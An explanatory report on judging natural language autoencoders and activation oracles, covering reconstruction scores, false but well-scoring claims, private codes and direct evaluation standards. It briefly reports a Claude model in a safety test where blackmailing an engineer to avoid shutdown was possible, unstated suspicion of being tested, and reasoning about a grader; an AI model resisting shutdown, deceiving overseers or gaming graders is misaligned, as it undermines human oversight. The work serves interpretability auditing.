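# Judging explanations of model activations directly, instead of by reconstruction

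## What is an activation explanation, and how is it scored by reconstruction?

An activation explanation is a plain-language description of what a language model's internal state encodes at one moment of its processing. Another language model, trained for the purpose, writes it. Several research groups have built such explainers since 2024. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published one that learns mostly without labelled answers and is scored by reconstruction. A further model tries to rebuild the internal state from the text alone, and the closer the rebuilt state is to the original, the higher the explanation scores. This measure is appealing largely because it needs no human marker and no prior knowledge of what the state encodes. But it is indirect, because it doesn't compare the text with the facts.

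### Activations, and why anyone wants them in words

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds something to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the total after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

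h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

Here h_0 is the vector for the bare token. Attn_k is what layer k's attention module adds, bringing in information from other token positions, and MLP_k is what the layer's multi-layer perceptron adds, transforming each position separately. In this report, an activation is this total at one layer and one token position of the target model, which is the model being studied. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public demonstration site, offers explainers for layer 41 of Google's Gemma 27B and layer 53 of Meta's Llama 70B.

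Because attention carries information along the text, the activation at the last word of a paragraph can encode the topic, the language, something about the writer, and the words likely to come next. Nobody can read this information from the activation's numbers one at a time because, as Barez and colleagues explain, individual units often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. Older tools leave some of the work to the researcher. A linear probe tests for one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activation into a weighted sum of learned components, and the researcher must then inspect and label each one.

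People want plain-language explanations of activations largely for auditing, the investigation of a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. What a model writes can differ from what its activations encode. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations of the activations included the line "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model's written reasoning contained no such suspicion. The finding is hard to confirm because there is no independent record of what the model "believed" in that test.

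In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before any appeared in the output. This led Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, to suspect faulty training data. They did later find prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. Auditors have also used the method on later models. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, mention that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, it revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

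### Activation oracles

The older family of explainers learns from questions with known answers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) defined the task as answering open-ended questions about a model's activations in natural language, and fine-tuned a language model on activations paired with questions and answers. Because nobody can read the correct answers from the activations, they controlled the conversation that produced them. If the target model is instructed to talk like a pirate, the correct answer to a question about the assistant's tone is already known, and the explainer can learn to recover it from the activations alone.

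Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training and gave these explainers their current name. An activation oracle is a language model whose prompt contains a layer number, one or more placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder the software adds an activation from the target model to the oracle's own vector early in its processing, after rescaling the activation to the same length as that vector. The oracle then answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

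- questions about the target model's instructions, taken from the LatentQA data;
- yes/no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive;
- requests to predict the tokens just before or just after the activation, which need no labelling and so can draw on any text at all.

The activations came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. One test used models fine-tuned to play the game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though its training included no activations from fine-tuned models. That rate is low, but the word appeared nowhere in the text given to the target model.

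Because the correct answers are on record, a researcher can mark an oracle right or wrong without reconstruction. But an oracle covers only what someone thought to ask, and the question itself gives it a cue for a plausible guess. Anthropic's short account of the method notes that an oracle may also draw a conclusion that the target model never drew. For example, the activations might encode several facts about a user, from which the oracle might infer the answer "Irish". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination, vagueness and text inversion among the method's open problems. In text inversion, the oracle recovers the input text from the activation and answers from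 that text, so a correct answer is weak evidence of what the target model had made of it.

### Natural language autoencoders

Supervised training of this kind is limited to cases where the answer is already known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted an explainer that would describe an activation unprompted, on any text, so they needed a training signal that didn't require anyone to know the right description. They took it from the autoencoder, a standard machine learning design in which one network compresses an input into a short code and another restores the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the code is English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) credits the idea to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues and, independently, to Chalnev.

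Both halves of an NLA, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, start as copies of the target model, which stays frozen. The verbalizer is a full copy, prompted to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a fixed constant, replaces the usual embedding of one special token in the prompt. The reconstructor is a copy cut off after layer ℓ, the layer the activation came from. It receives the explanation inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (with a constant offset) turns its vector at the final token into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor never receives the source text that the target model read.

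Training begins with a supervised phase because the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the model, which has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word and produces nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages of text off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe the truncated passage. They instructed Opus to pick out the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer then learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. Opus had access only to the passage, not the activation, so its descriptions are educated guesses about what a model might encode, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they introduce unknown biases.

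The main phase repeats one cycle many times:

1. The target model processes a batch of text, and the software records an activation h from each passage.
2. For each h the verbalizer samples a group of candidate explanations z. Bazzani and Mossing, who ran the recipe on the open model Qwen3-8B, used eight candidates per activation and 500 rounds.
3. The reconstructor turns each z into a vector ĥ.
4. The squared distance between h and ĥ, with its sign reversed, becomes the reward for that z. A reinforcement-learning algorithm compares the candidates within each group and makes explanations like the better ones more probable.
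5. On the same batch the reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, with the sampled explanations as input and the true activations as targets.

Both halves thus work to reduce one quantity, the average reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over activations h and sampled explanations z

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it outputs discrete words, and the reconstructor's error cannot pass back through them as a gradient. Its reward also includes a KL divergence penalty that grows as its word probabilities move away from those of the model produced by the supervised phase.

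That penalty and the supervised start help keep z readable and related in meaning to what h encodes. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, nothing in L requires either. In early experiments without the supervised start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The length limit gives some protection against copying. Explanations run to fewer than 500 tokens and many source texts are longer, so the verbalizer cannot succeed simply by copying all the preceding text, though it does sometimes quote sentences.

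### The round-trip score

A raw squared error means little without a yardstick, since activations of some models vary more than those of others. The usual report is therefore the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation over the whole collection of text. The denominator is the error of a lazy reconstructor that returns the mean every time, whatever the explanation. An FVE of 0 is no better than that, and an FVE of 1 is perfect.

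Cosine similarity, the other common measure, compares only the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the released NLAs scale both the original and the rebuilt activation to length 1. The squared error between two vectors of that length equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so a smaller error always means their directions are closer.

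A toy case with two numbers per activation makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the whole collection consists of activations A and B.

| | Original h | Rebuilt ĥ | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The average error is 0.24. The mean activation is (0.7, 0.1), and each original lies at a squared distance of 0.50 from it. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.50 = 0.52, while the average cosine is 0.88. A reconstructor that always returned the direction of the mean would reach a cosine of about 0.71 here without using the explanations, because A and B share part of their direction. FVE does not count that shared part. FVE is also computed over a collection of activations, whereas squared error and cosine can be computed for a single explanation. All three measures depend on the reconstructor's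 skill as well as the quality of the text.

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, FVE was typically around 0.3 to 0.4 after the supervised phase and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen H100s. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and reached about 0.75. So a few paragraphs of English can contain most of what distinguishes one activation from another, at least for a reconstructor trained on that verbalizer's output.

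It is less clear what a human reader can learn from the English. Lek and colleagues give an example from an NLA for a Qwen model, where the source text reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The explanation has the theme right, that somebody's real full name is being revealed, but it gives three different wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. The last two surnames look like garbled versions of Grizzell. An auditor who had only the explanation would learn something true about the kind of statement the target model was processing, but would come away with a false name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the source text at a substantial rate in their own NLAs, and advise reading explanations for their themes.

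A high round-trip score doesn't necessarily mean that the text is true, because an explanation can evidently identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* recounts an early example from Chalnev, whose system produced explanations specific enough to pick out the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the system did.

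The alternative is to judge the explanation's content directly. One test is whether its claims agree with the source text, a reference description, or the target model's behaviour and internals. Another is whether a reader who has only the explanation can use it to answer questions with known answers. The round-trip score measures only whether a reconstructor can recover the vector from the explanation.

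## Why can an explanation with false claims still reconstruct the activation?

A false claim can survive NLA training whenever correcting it would not bring the reconstructed vector closer to the original. The wrong detail may have too little effect on the vector to change the reconstruction much. It may even improve the reconstruction, if the reconstructor has learned to treat it as a sign of something else. And some true details would not improve the reconstruction even with the best possible reconstructor, so training does not push the verbalizer to get them right. Each of these explanations needs its own evidence, because a test that rules out one often leaves the others open.

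### One score for the whole explanation

The verbalizer receives one reward for the whole text, so an explanation that gets the topic, genre and likely next words right can score well even if it gives the wrong surname, as in the Grizzell example.

To find out how much individual claims contribute, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed them one at a time and measured the effect on a rescaled cosine similarity:

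r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt vectors and activations they don't belong to. So r̃ is 0 at this chance level and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For example, if the floor were 0.2, a cosine of 0.6 would give an r̃ of 0.5.

Dingeto then defines the grounding of a claim c in an explanation z as the drop in this score when c alone is flipped to a false alternative:

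Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z with c flipped)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a chosen threshold. This measures only how sensitive the reconstructor is to the claim, so false claims can count as grounded and true claims can fail the test.

A language model writes the flipped versions, and the result depends heavily on how much else it changes. The first model Dingeto tried made a valid edit only 68.4% of the time. In most of the other cases it also rewrote surrounding material, and those extra changes made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. The audit therefore used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

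Dingeto applied the method to 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, run on ordinary web text. The explanations reconstructed the activations well, with an r̃ of 0.84. But only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10. For nearly all of these claims, substituting a different name, number or quotation would have barely changed the reward.

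Dingeto points out that the 2% is a lower bound, because the score doesn't detect everything an activation encodes. In a control where the topic was known to be present, a related test recovered it only 28% of the time. But even if the audit missed three grounded claims for every one it found, more than 90% of the claims would still be ungrounded.

The audit covered specific claims, but the score seems to come mostly from the general meaning of the text. When Dingeto masked all the content words in the explanations, r̃ fell from 0.84 to 0.04. Masking the function words, such as "the" and "of", lowered it only to 0.72. So the reconstructor depends on what the explanation is about, but very little on any one detail.

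One reason may be that the activation contains few of the source text's details. Dingeto trained linear probes to recover facts about the text from a single activation. After correction for chance, the probes recovered specific facts with about 6% accuracy and the gist with about 18%. The verbalizer still writes specifics, which it probably learned to do in its supervised phase, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to "be specific and precise" when generating the training descriptions. If the activation doesn't contain the right name, and the reconstructor makes little use of whatever name appears, nothing in the loss discourages the verbalizer from inventing one.

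Linear probes can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form, so the 6% is not a firm limit on what the activation holds. Reading a later layer might help a little. For 316 false claims with a known correct value, Dingeto checked whether that value was among the 50 words that the target model's output layer ranked highest. It was there for 0.6% of the claims at the layer the NLA reads and for 10.1% at layer 27.

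False claims can lower the score even less when someone chooses them to preserve it. In another of Dingeto's experiments, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with a false one. The experiment used a version of the small model Pythia-160M with extra training to keep certain words easy to read from its activations. A randomly chosen false word lowered r̃ by 0.173, but the false word that best preserved the score lowered it by only 0.022. An auditor who trusted the score would have little chance of noticing a false word chosen this way.

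### False statements that help

The reconstruction does depend on some false claims, so correcting them would lower the score. To study these claims, Dingeto needed to know exactly what was true of each activation, and so used artificial stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 such stories and recorded activations after the object but before the activity. These activations cannot encode the last two slots, because the model has not reached them. A small NLA, trained in the usual two phases, then described the activations.

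In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation, which scored 0.94 on reconstruction, put her at a market with a mirror, about to paint and then find a shell.

| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in r̃ when flipped | Result at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, ungrounded |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | false, grounded |
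| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | false, grounded |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | false, ungrounded |

The only true statement contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction, which relied on three false ones. This can happen because the verbalizer and the reconstructor are trained together. If the verbalizer happens to write "market" for a certain group of activations, the reconstructor learns to turn "market" into a vector typical of that group. The verbalizer is then rewarded for writing "market" for those activations, whether or not the word's English meaning describes them.

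Dingeto calls such labels private codes and found them in all five sandbox runs that used standard training. In those runs, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true ones by 0.30 to 0.80. To check that the labels were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on that verbalizer's output. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, which they would not have if the new reconstructor were simply worse.

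These results come from template stories with a tiny vocabulary. The same pattern appeared in an NLA for the ordinary version of Pythia-160M, where 48% of the words tested were grounded at the 0.02 threshold but only 6% were true. Dingeto does not report it for the released Qwen NLA, whose false details mostly had no effect. So this kind of training can produce private codes, but there is no direct evidence yet that they account for the errors in the larger NLAs people use.

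### Telling activations apart

Training ranks candidate explanations only by how close their reconstructed vectors are to the target, and no step checks whether the explanations are true. An explanation with false claims can therefore rank highest if it contains whatever distinguishes this activation from others.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests how much these two abilities differ. The experiment used one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. A released Qwen2.5-7B NLA explained each activation, and the experiment compared each explanation with up to eight competing texts. The NLA's reconstructor converted every text into a vector, and the text's score was the cosine between that vector and the true activation. The outcome was the share of competitors that the original explanation outscored,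 which would be 50% by chance.

This set-up favors the NLA because the reconstructor was trained with this verbalizer and the scoring uses the true activation, which a human auditor can't read.

The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. Harder competitors were made by having another language model change a single claim in the original, which left 96 to 98% of the tokens unchanged. For example, one user asked about trademark compliance, and the altered copy had "copyright" instead. Many of the changes were harmless, such as "advantages" for "benefits", so a separate judge model checked each one. It confirmed a change of meaning in only 48% of the one-claim versions. Against those confirmed versions, the original won 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points over 35 conversations. Falsifying two or four claims instead of one made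 no clear difference.

A second test was to identify which of the 40 activations a text described. Falsifying the explanations barely changed the success rate, which was 0.950 for the originals and 0.949 for the falsified copies. Chance was 0.025.

The vector rebuilt from an original explanation already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the rebuilt vector by about 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to the existing error, so the distance to the true activation hardly changes. By Pythagoras, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or about 22.06 degrees. This increase of 0.06 degrees matches the average that the study measured for the one-claim rivals. Activations of this model have 3,584 dimensions, and in a space that large nearly every small random step is almost at right angles to the existing error. By contrast, substituting another conversation's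 explanation increased the error by 23.86 degrees.

A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as a false claim did. The reconstructor's output thus depends more on the wording than on whether any single claim is true.

The 60.2% comes from one NLA and one random seed. Its 95% interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so it is compatible with both chance and a moderate ability to prefer the true version. There are signs of some ability, since the original won only 48% to 51% of the time when the experimenters swapped single words mechanically, without aiming to make a claim false.

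Another problem is that the design treats the NLA's own explanation as true. NLA explanations contain many false claims, so some of the rivals presumably replaced one false claim with another. In those cases, even a score that tracked truth perfectly would come out near 50%. The near-chance result may therefore exaggerate the weakness. The retrieval result, that a text with an added error still identified its activation as well as before, doesn't depend on this assumption.

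### Details that leave the average unchanged

A better reconstructor might detect more of the false claims, but Lek and colleagues show that part of the problem would remain even with the best possible one.

Suppose that an explanation z fits several different activations. The reconstructor has to return a single vector u for all of them. Write H for the activation, which varies. With both vectors scaled to length 1, as in the released NLAs, the squared error is 2 − 2 H·u, where H·u is their cosine similarity. Averaging over all the activations that fit z replaces H with their mean, μ(z), and gives 2 − 2 μ(z)·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as the mean, and so

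lowest expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

The formula no longer includes the spread of the activations around their mean. Adding a detail that narrows down the possibilities without changing the mean therefore doesn't change the loss, so the verbalizer gets no reward for including it.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with activations that can point in only four directions, all equally likely: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). The first two rows of the table are their example, and the other two are for comparison.

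| What the explanation conveys | Activations still possible | Mean | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "Right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" are equally informative, since each rules out two of the four possibilities. But "horizontal" doesn't reduce the loss at all, while "right or up" removes most of it. In the "horizontal" row, if the reconstructor guesses "right", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2. If it guesses "up", the error is always 2.

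The same calculation applies to false claims. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right or left, and the explanation wrongly describes it as "vertical". The expected loss is still 2 whatever unit vector the reconstructor returns, so the verbalizer's expected loss is the same whether it gets this point right or wrong.

If praise and criticism pushed an activation in opposite directions, the claim "the writer is passing judgement on somebody" could be true and useful to a human reader, but on its own it would not help the reconstructor choose a direction. In general, an extra detail lowers an ideal reconstructor's loss only if it changes the best single guess.

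Real activations are unlikely to cancel this neatly. The derivation also assumes an optimal reconstructor and a verbalizer that has stopped changing, and it doesn't measure how much of a real explanation lies in the gap. It explains why true details may go unrewarded more directly than why false ones appear. Still, unlike a private code, this gap would remain with a different reconstructor. Closing it would require a different loss, such as one that rewards narrowing the whole range of possible activations, which Lek and colleagues later try.

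### Different starting points, similar scores

If many different texts can lead to the same reconstruction, something other than the score must determine which one the verbalizer writes. The obvious candidate is the supervised phase, in which the verbalizer learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what the target model might be encoding. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, altered those guesses in various ways and retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B.

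Zhang and Turner found that the NLAs were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements in the guesses and to guesses with a prevailing sentiment. But when they started an NLA on entirely implausible statements, it reconstructed activations almost as accurately as the normal version, even though nearly all of its statements were implausible. According to the summary in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the final FVE was 0.68 for the implausible NLA and 0.70 for the normal one. A language model judged 0.7% of the implausible NLA's claims to be plausible, compared with 7.6% of the normal one's.

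To reconstruct activations, the verbalizer and reconstructor must learn a consistent link between kinds of activation and kinds of text, and implausible text can provide that link as well as plausible text. The KL penalty then discourages the verbalizer from moving far from its starting point, whatever that was.

Reinforcement learning did not reliably make the explanations more plausible either. During training, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% in the normal NLA and rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the implausible NLA. If reconstruction strongly favoured true statements, both shares should have risen.

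These percentages depend on an automated judge of whether each claim was plausible given the conversation and the world in general, which is a looser standard than truth. The exact figure of 7.6% deserves little weight, and the study covers only one target model. The comparison between the two NLAs is more robust than either percentage because the same kind of judgement applies to both. It shows that an auditor who had only the FVE could hardly tell a normal NLA from one that writes almost nothing plausible.

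### Evidence in favour of the score

Reconstruction depends partly on whether an explanation's claims are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into claims and check each one against the source text. They then deleted one claim at a time, ran the reconstructor on the rest, and measured the change in error. Deleting true claims increased the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones.

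This rules out the most pessimistic view, that true and false claims contribute equally to the reconstruction and any accuracy is accidental. It also gives the verbalizer some incentive to make true claims. But the trends were noisy on individual transcripts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is "only a weak per-claim verifier". The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training in their own runs, though they note that one might have expected it to fall given this result. It rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on open models.

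The deletion test and Dingeto's flip test measure different things, so their results can differ without contradiction. For example, an explanation of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty might name the wrong king. Deleting that claim removes the error, but it also removes the correct information that the text concerns Korean history, which helps the reconstructor. Flipping the claim to name a different king keeps that information. So deleting a false claim can affect reconstruction even when flipping it does not. This fits the finding that related false claims were more useful than unrelated ones.

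Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme are true more often than claims about specific details, which complicates the main result. If themes also carry most of the information that the reconstructor uses, then deleting true claims would do more harm on average than deleting false ones, even if the reconstructor were unaffected by whether a detail was correct. The two tests also used different models, and neither was designed to replace false claims with correct ones, which would show more directly how much an error harms reconstruction.

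The verbalizer might also hide information in its choice of synonyms, its punctuation or the order of its points, rather than in what the text says. If it did, rewriting the text should destroy the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training.

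Other tests gave similar results. In Dingeto's audit of the Qwen NLA, paraphrased explanations kept 89% of their score. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the median paraphrase did 2.1% as much damage as substituting an explanation of a different activation. The same work cites Anurin's finding that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbalizer, with a loss equivalent to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Explanations in a completely private language would not transfer like that, though the size of the loss suggests that some of the gain is specific to each pair of verbalizer and reconstructor.

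Shuffling the individual words of an explanation, rather than its bullet points, left only 37% of the score in Dingeto's audit. One would expect this from a model that reads sentences, so it isn't evidence of a code. More puzzlingly, about 5% of the paraphrases in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* lost more than a quarter of the distance to another activation's explanation, even though a judge had found their meaning unchanged. A reader can't tell from the text which paraphrases these will be.

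The explanations therefore convey information mostly through their English meaning rather than through hidden features of their wording. This is no evidence that they are true, since a faithful paraphrase of a false claim is also false. If "mirror" has come to stand for a compass, a French translation that says "miroir" may well preserve that code, provided the reconstructor understands French. Detecting such a code requires a record of what is true and, ideally, a second reconstructor that was not trained with the verbalizer.

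One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rewrites may even count against the explanations. They had a model make the text more coherent, which included removing statements that contradicted each other, and FVE fell substantially. They regard the drop as expected because the rewrite removes information, and don't consider it clear evidence of a code. That is reasonable, but contradictory statements cannot all be true. If removing them lowered the score, some of the information the reconstructor used probably came from false claims.

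## What can an explanation be judged against, if nobody knows what the activation encodes?

Anthropic argues that because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, "we can't directly check whether an explanation is accurate". It therefore relies on reconstruction instead. On this view, a judge who rules explanations true or false has no known correct answer to compare them with.

Nobody has a list of everything that an activation's several thousand numbers encode, so nobody can certify that an explanation of it is complete. Checking a single claim requires knowing much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit the general problem, but they still evaluated their NLAs in five settings where they could anticipate some of what the activation would contain. A reconstruction can be compared with the original vector, which is known exactly, but that comparison measures how closely the vector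 was rebuilt rather than whether the explanation's claims are true.

### Five partial standards

Suppose the target model reads "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and an explainer describes the activation at the last word like this:

> A geography question that mentions Dallas. The state is Texas, and the model is using it to find the capital, Austin.

This invented explanation mixes three kinds of claim that *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* separates. The mention of Dallas is a claim about the input. The mention of Texas, a word that isn't in the text, is a claim about the hidden state. The statement that the model is using Texas to find Austin is a claim about the process, which is usually what an auditor cares about. An outsider can check only the first kind without access to what the model knows. The other two raise the problem of finding out what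 a model knows when there is no independent record of it, which alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers can use five standards, each of which covers some of these claims.

An explanation is easiest to judge against the source text. A judge can immediately confirm that the text mentions Dallas. This shows that the claim is true of the target model's input, but the explainer may have guessed it, and the target model may not have used that information. The claim about Texas is harder to judge. A judge who requires support in the text has to reject it, while one who allows general knowledge will accept it along with other true statements about Texas that the target model never represented.

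Researchers can also plant a fact. They could fine-tune the target model on documents that place an invented town, Velmora, in Texas, and then ask for the capital of the state containing Velmora. If an explanation mentions Texas, that information could not have come from the text of the question. It might still be a lucky guess, so the test needs many towns in many states. The Taboo models with their secret words work on this principle, as do the tasks in which Bazzani and Mossing test whether an NLA can detect that a hint misled the target model.

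When an explainer correctly reports a planted fact, it shows that it can recover that sort of fact from that model. It may do worse on an unaltered model, because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces that are unusually easy to detect. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using Taboo models whose fine-tuning data was 90% general conversation. A failure doesn't prove that the explainer is poor, because the fact may be stored in the model's weights but absent from the activation at the chosen layer and token.

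A judge can compare an explanation with a reference description, in which somebody has written down what a good explanation should contain. For the Dallas prompt, the reference might list Texas, a question about state capitals, and Austin as the next word. A match shows that the two descriptions agree. But the reference writer can't read the activation either and works from the text or from a theory of the task, so the explainer and the writer may have made the same plausible guess. A shared guess is more likely if the same model wrote the reference and the descriptions that the explainer first learned from. The reference may also omit something true that its writer didn't think of.

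An explanation can be checked against independent readouts of the same activation. A linear probe might detect Texas in it, or a sparse autoencoder might have an active component that researchers have labelled "Texas". Unlike the source text, agreement with a readout can show that the information is present in a form that a second method can find. It doesn't show that the target model uses the information, since later layers may ignore it. These tools are also coarse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between NLA explanations and sparse autoencoder components, but had trouble measuring it because the explanations were often more specific than the components. For example, an active Texas component supports the claim about Texas but doesn't show what the model is doing with that information.

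Researchers can test that last claim by intervening on the model. If they replace Texas with California inside the model and the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the explanation correctly predicted the activation's effect. This test goes further than any of the other standards, but it confirms only the part of the explanation that the prediction depended on. For example, "the model believes that the state is Texas" and "the model is retrieving facts about Texas" predict the same change, so the test can't distinguish between them.

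*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises this difficulty about explanations that describe the target model as suspecting a safety test. Such explanations become rarer when researchers make the test more realistic. We would expect this whether the activation encoded a belief about being tested or only the artificial look of the prompt.

### Sufficiency and faithfulness

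Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that a text can identify an internal state without explaining it. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the rebuilt vector comes to the original.
2. To bring it close, a text must pick out which state the target model was in. It doesn't have to describe what that state does.
3. An explanation is faithful if the role that it gives the state is the role that the state actually plays in producing the output.
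4. A statement about the role affects the score only through where its wording moves the rebuilt vector, whether or not the statement is true.
5. So a high score shows that the text is sufficient to recover the state. It does not show that the text is faithful.

They illustrate this with an explanation that lists words a state responds to, such as "sorry", and then interprets the state as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The list of words may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, the score would stay the same if the interpretation were deleted, or if it were replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new wording didn't shift the vector.

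"Faithful" has other meanings in this literature. Dingeto, for example, applies the word to single claims and explicitly excludes whether they describe the model's downstream computation. Results about one kind of faithfulness don't necessarily apply to another.

Šekrst and Geld's example of a proper test is an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced which internal features contributed to the answer. A feature for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If Texas had played no part in the original answer, the swap should have failed. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge the limitation that the features belong to a substitute network that imitates the model, although the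 researchers observed the effect in the real model's output.

Šekrst and Geld then compare two phrases that both refer to Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". If the reconstructor recovered only what the phrases have in common, both would get the same score. But they argue that only the first phrase shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin. They concede that the case is idealised, because a real activation holds much more than Texas and the two phrases would not reconstruct it identically.

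The pair is also less convincing than the experiment. "The state where Dallas is" describes Texas rather than the model, and only a reader who already knows the question could infer from it how the model reaches "Austin". A clearer pair would be "Texas, which the model will use to name a capital" and "Texas, which the model will use to choose a dialect". These give Texas different roles, and at most one is right about the Dallas prompt.

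A text sufficient to rebuild an activation must carry real information about it. The reconstructor never receives the source text, so anything it gets right about this activation in particular has to come from the explanation. A high-scoring explanation therefore can't be unrelated to the activation, but it can carry information through false statements. In Dingeto's artificial stories, the word "market" helped to rebuild an activation from a story set in a forest.

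A better version of the reply relies on experiments that edit an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an explanation of how Claude Opus 4.6 was planning a rhyme. They then shifted the model's activation in the direction that the edit had moved the rebuilt vector, and about half the time the model switched to the new rhyme. So words about a plan can change the rebuilt vector in a way that affects behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept the result, but point out that the researchers learned what the state does by steering the model and observing its output. A word that misdescribed the state but led the reconstructor to the same vector would have scored just as well.

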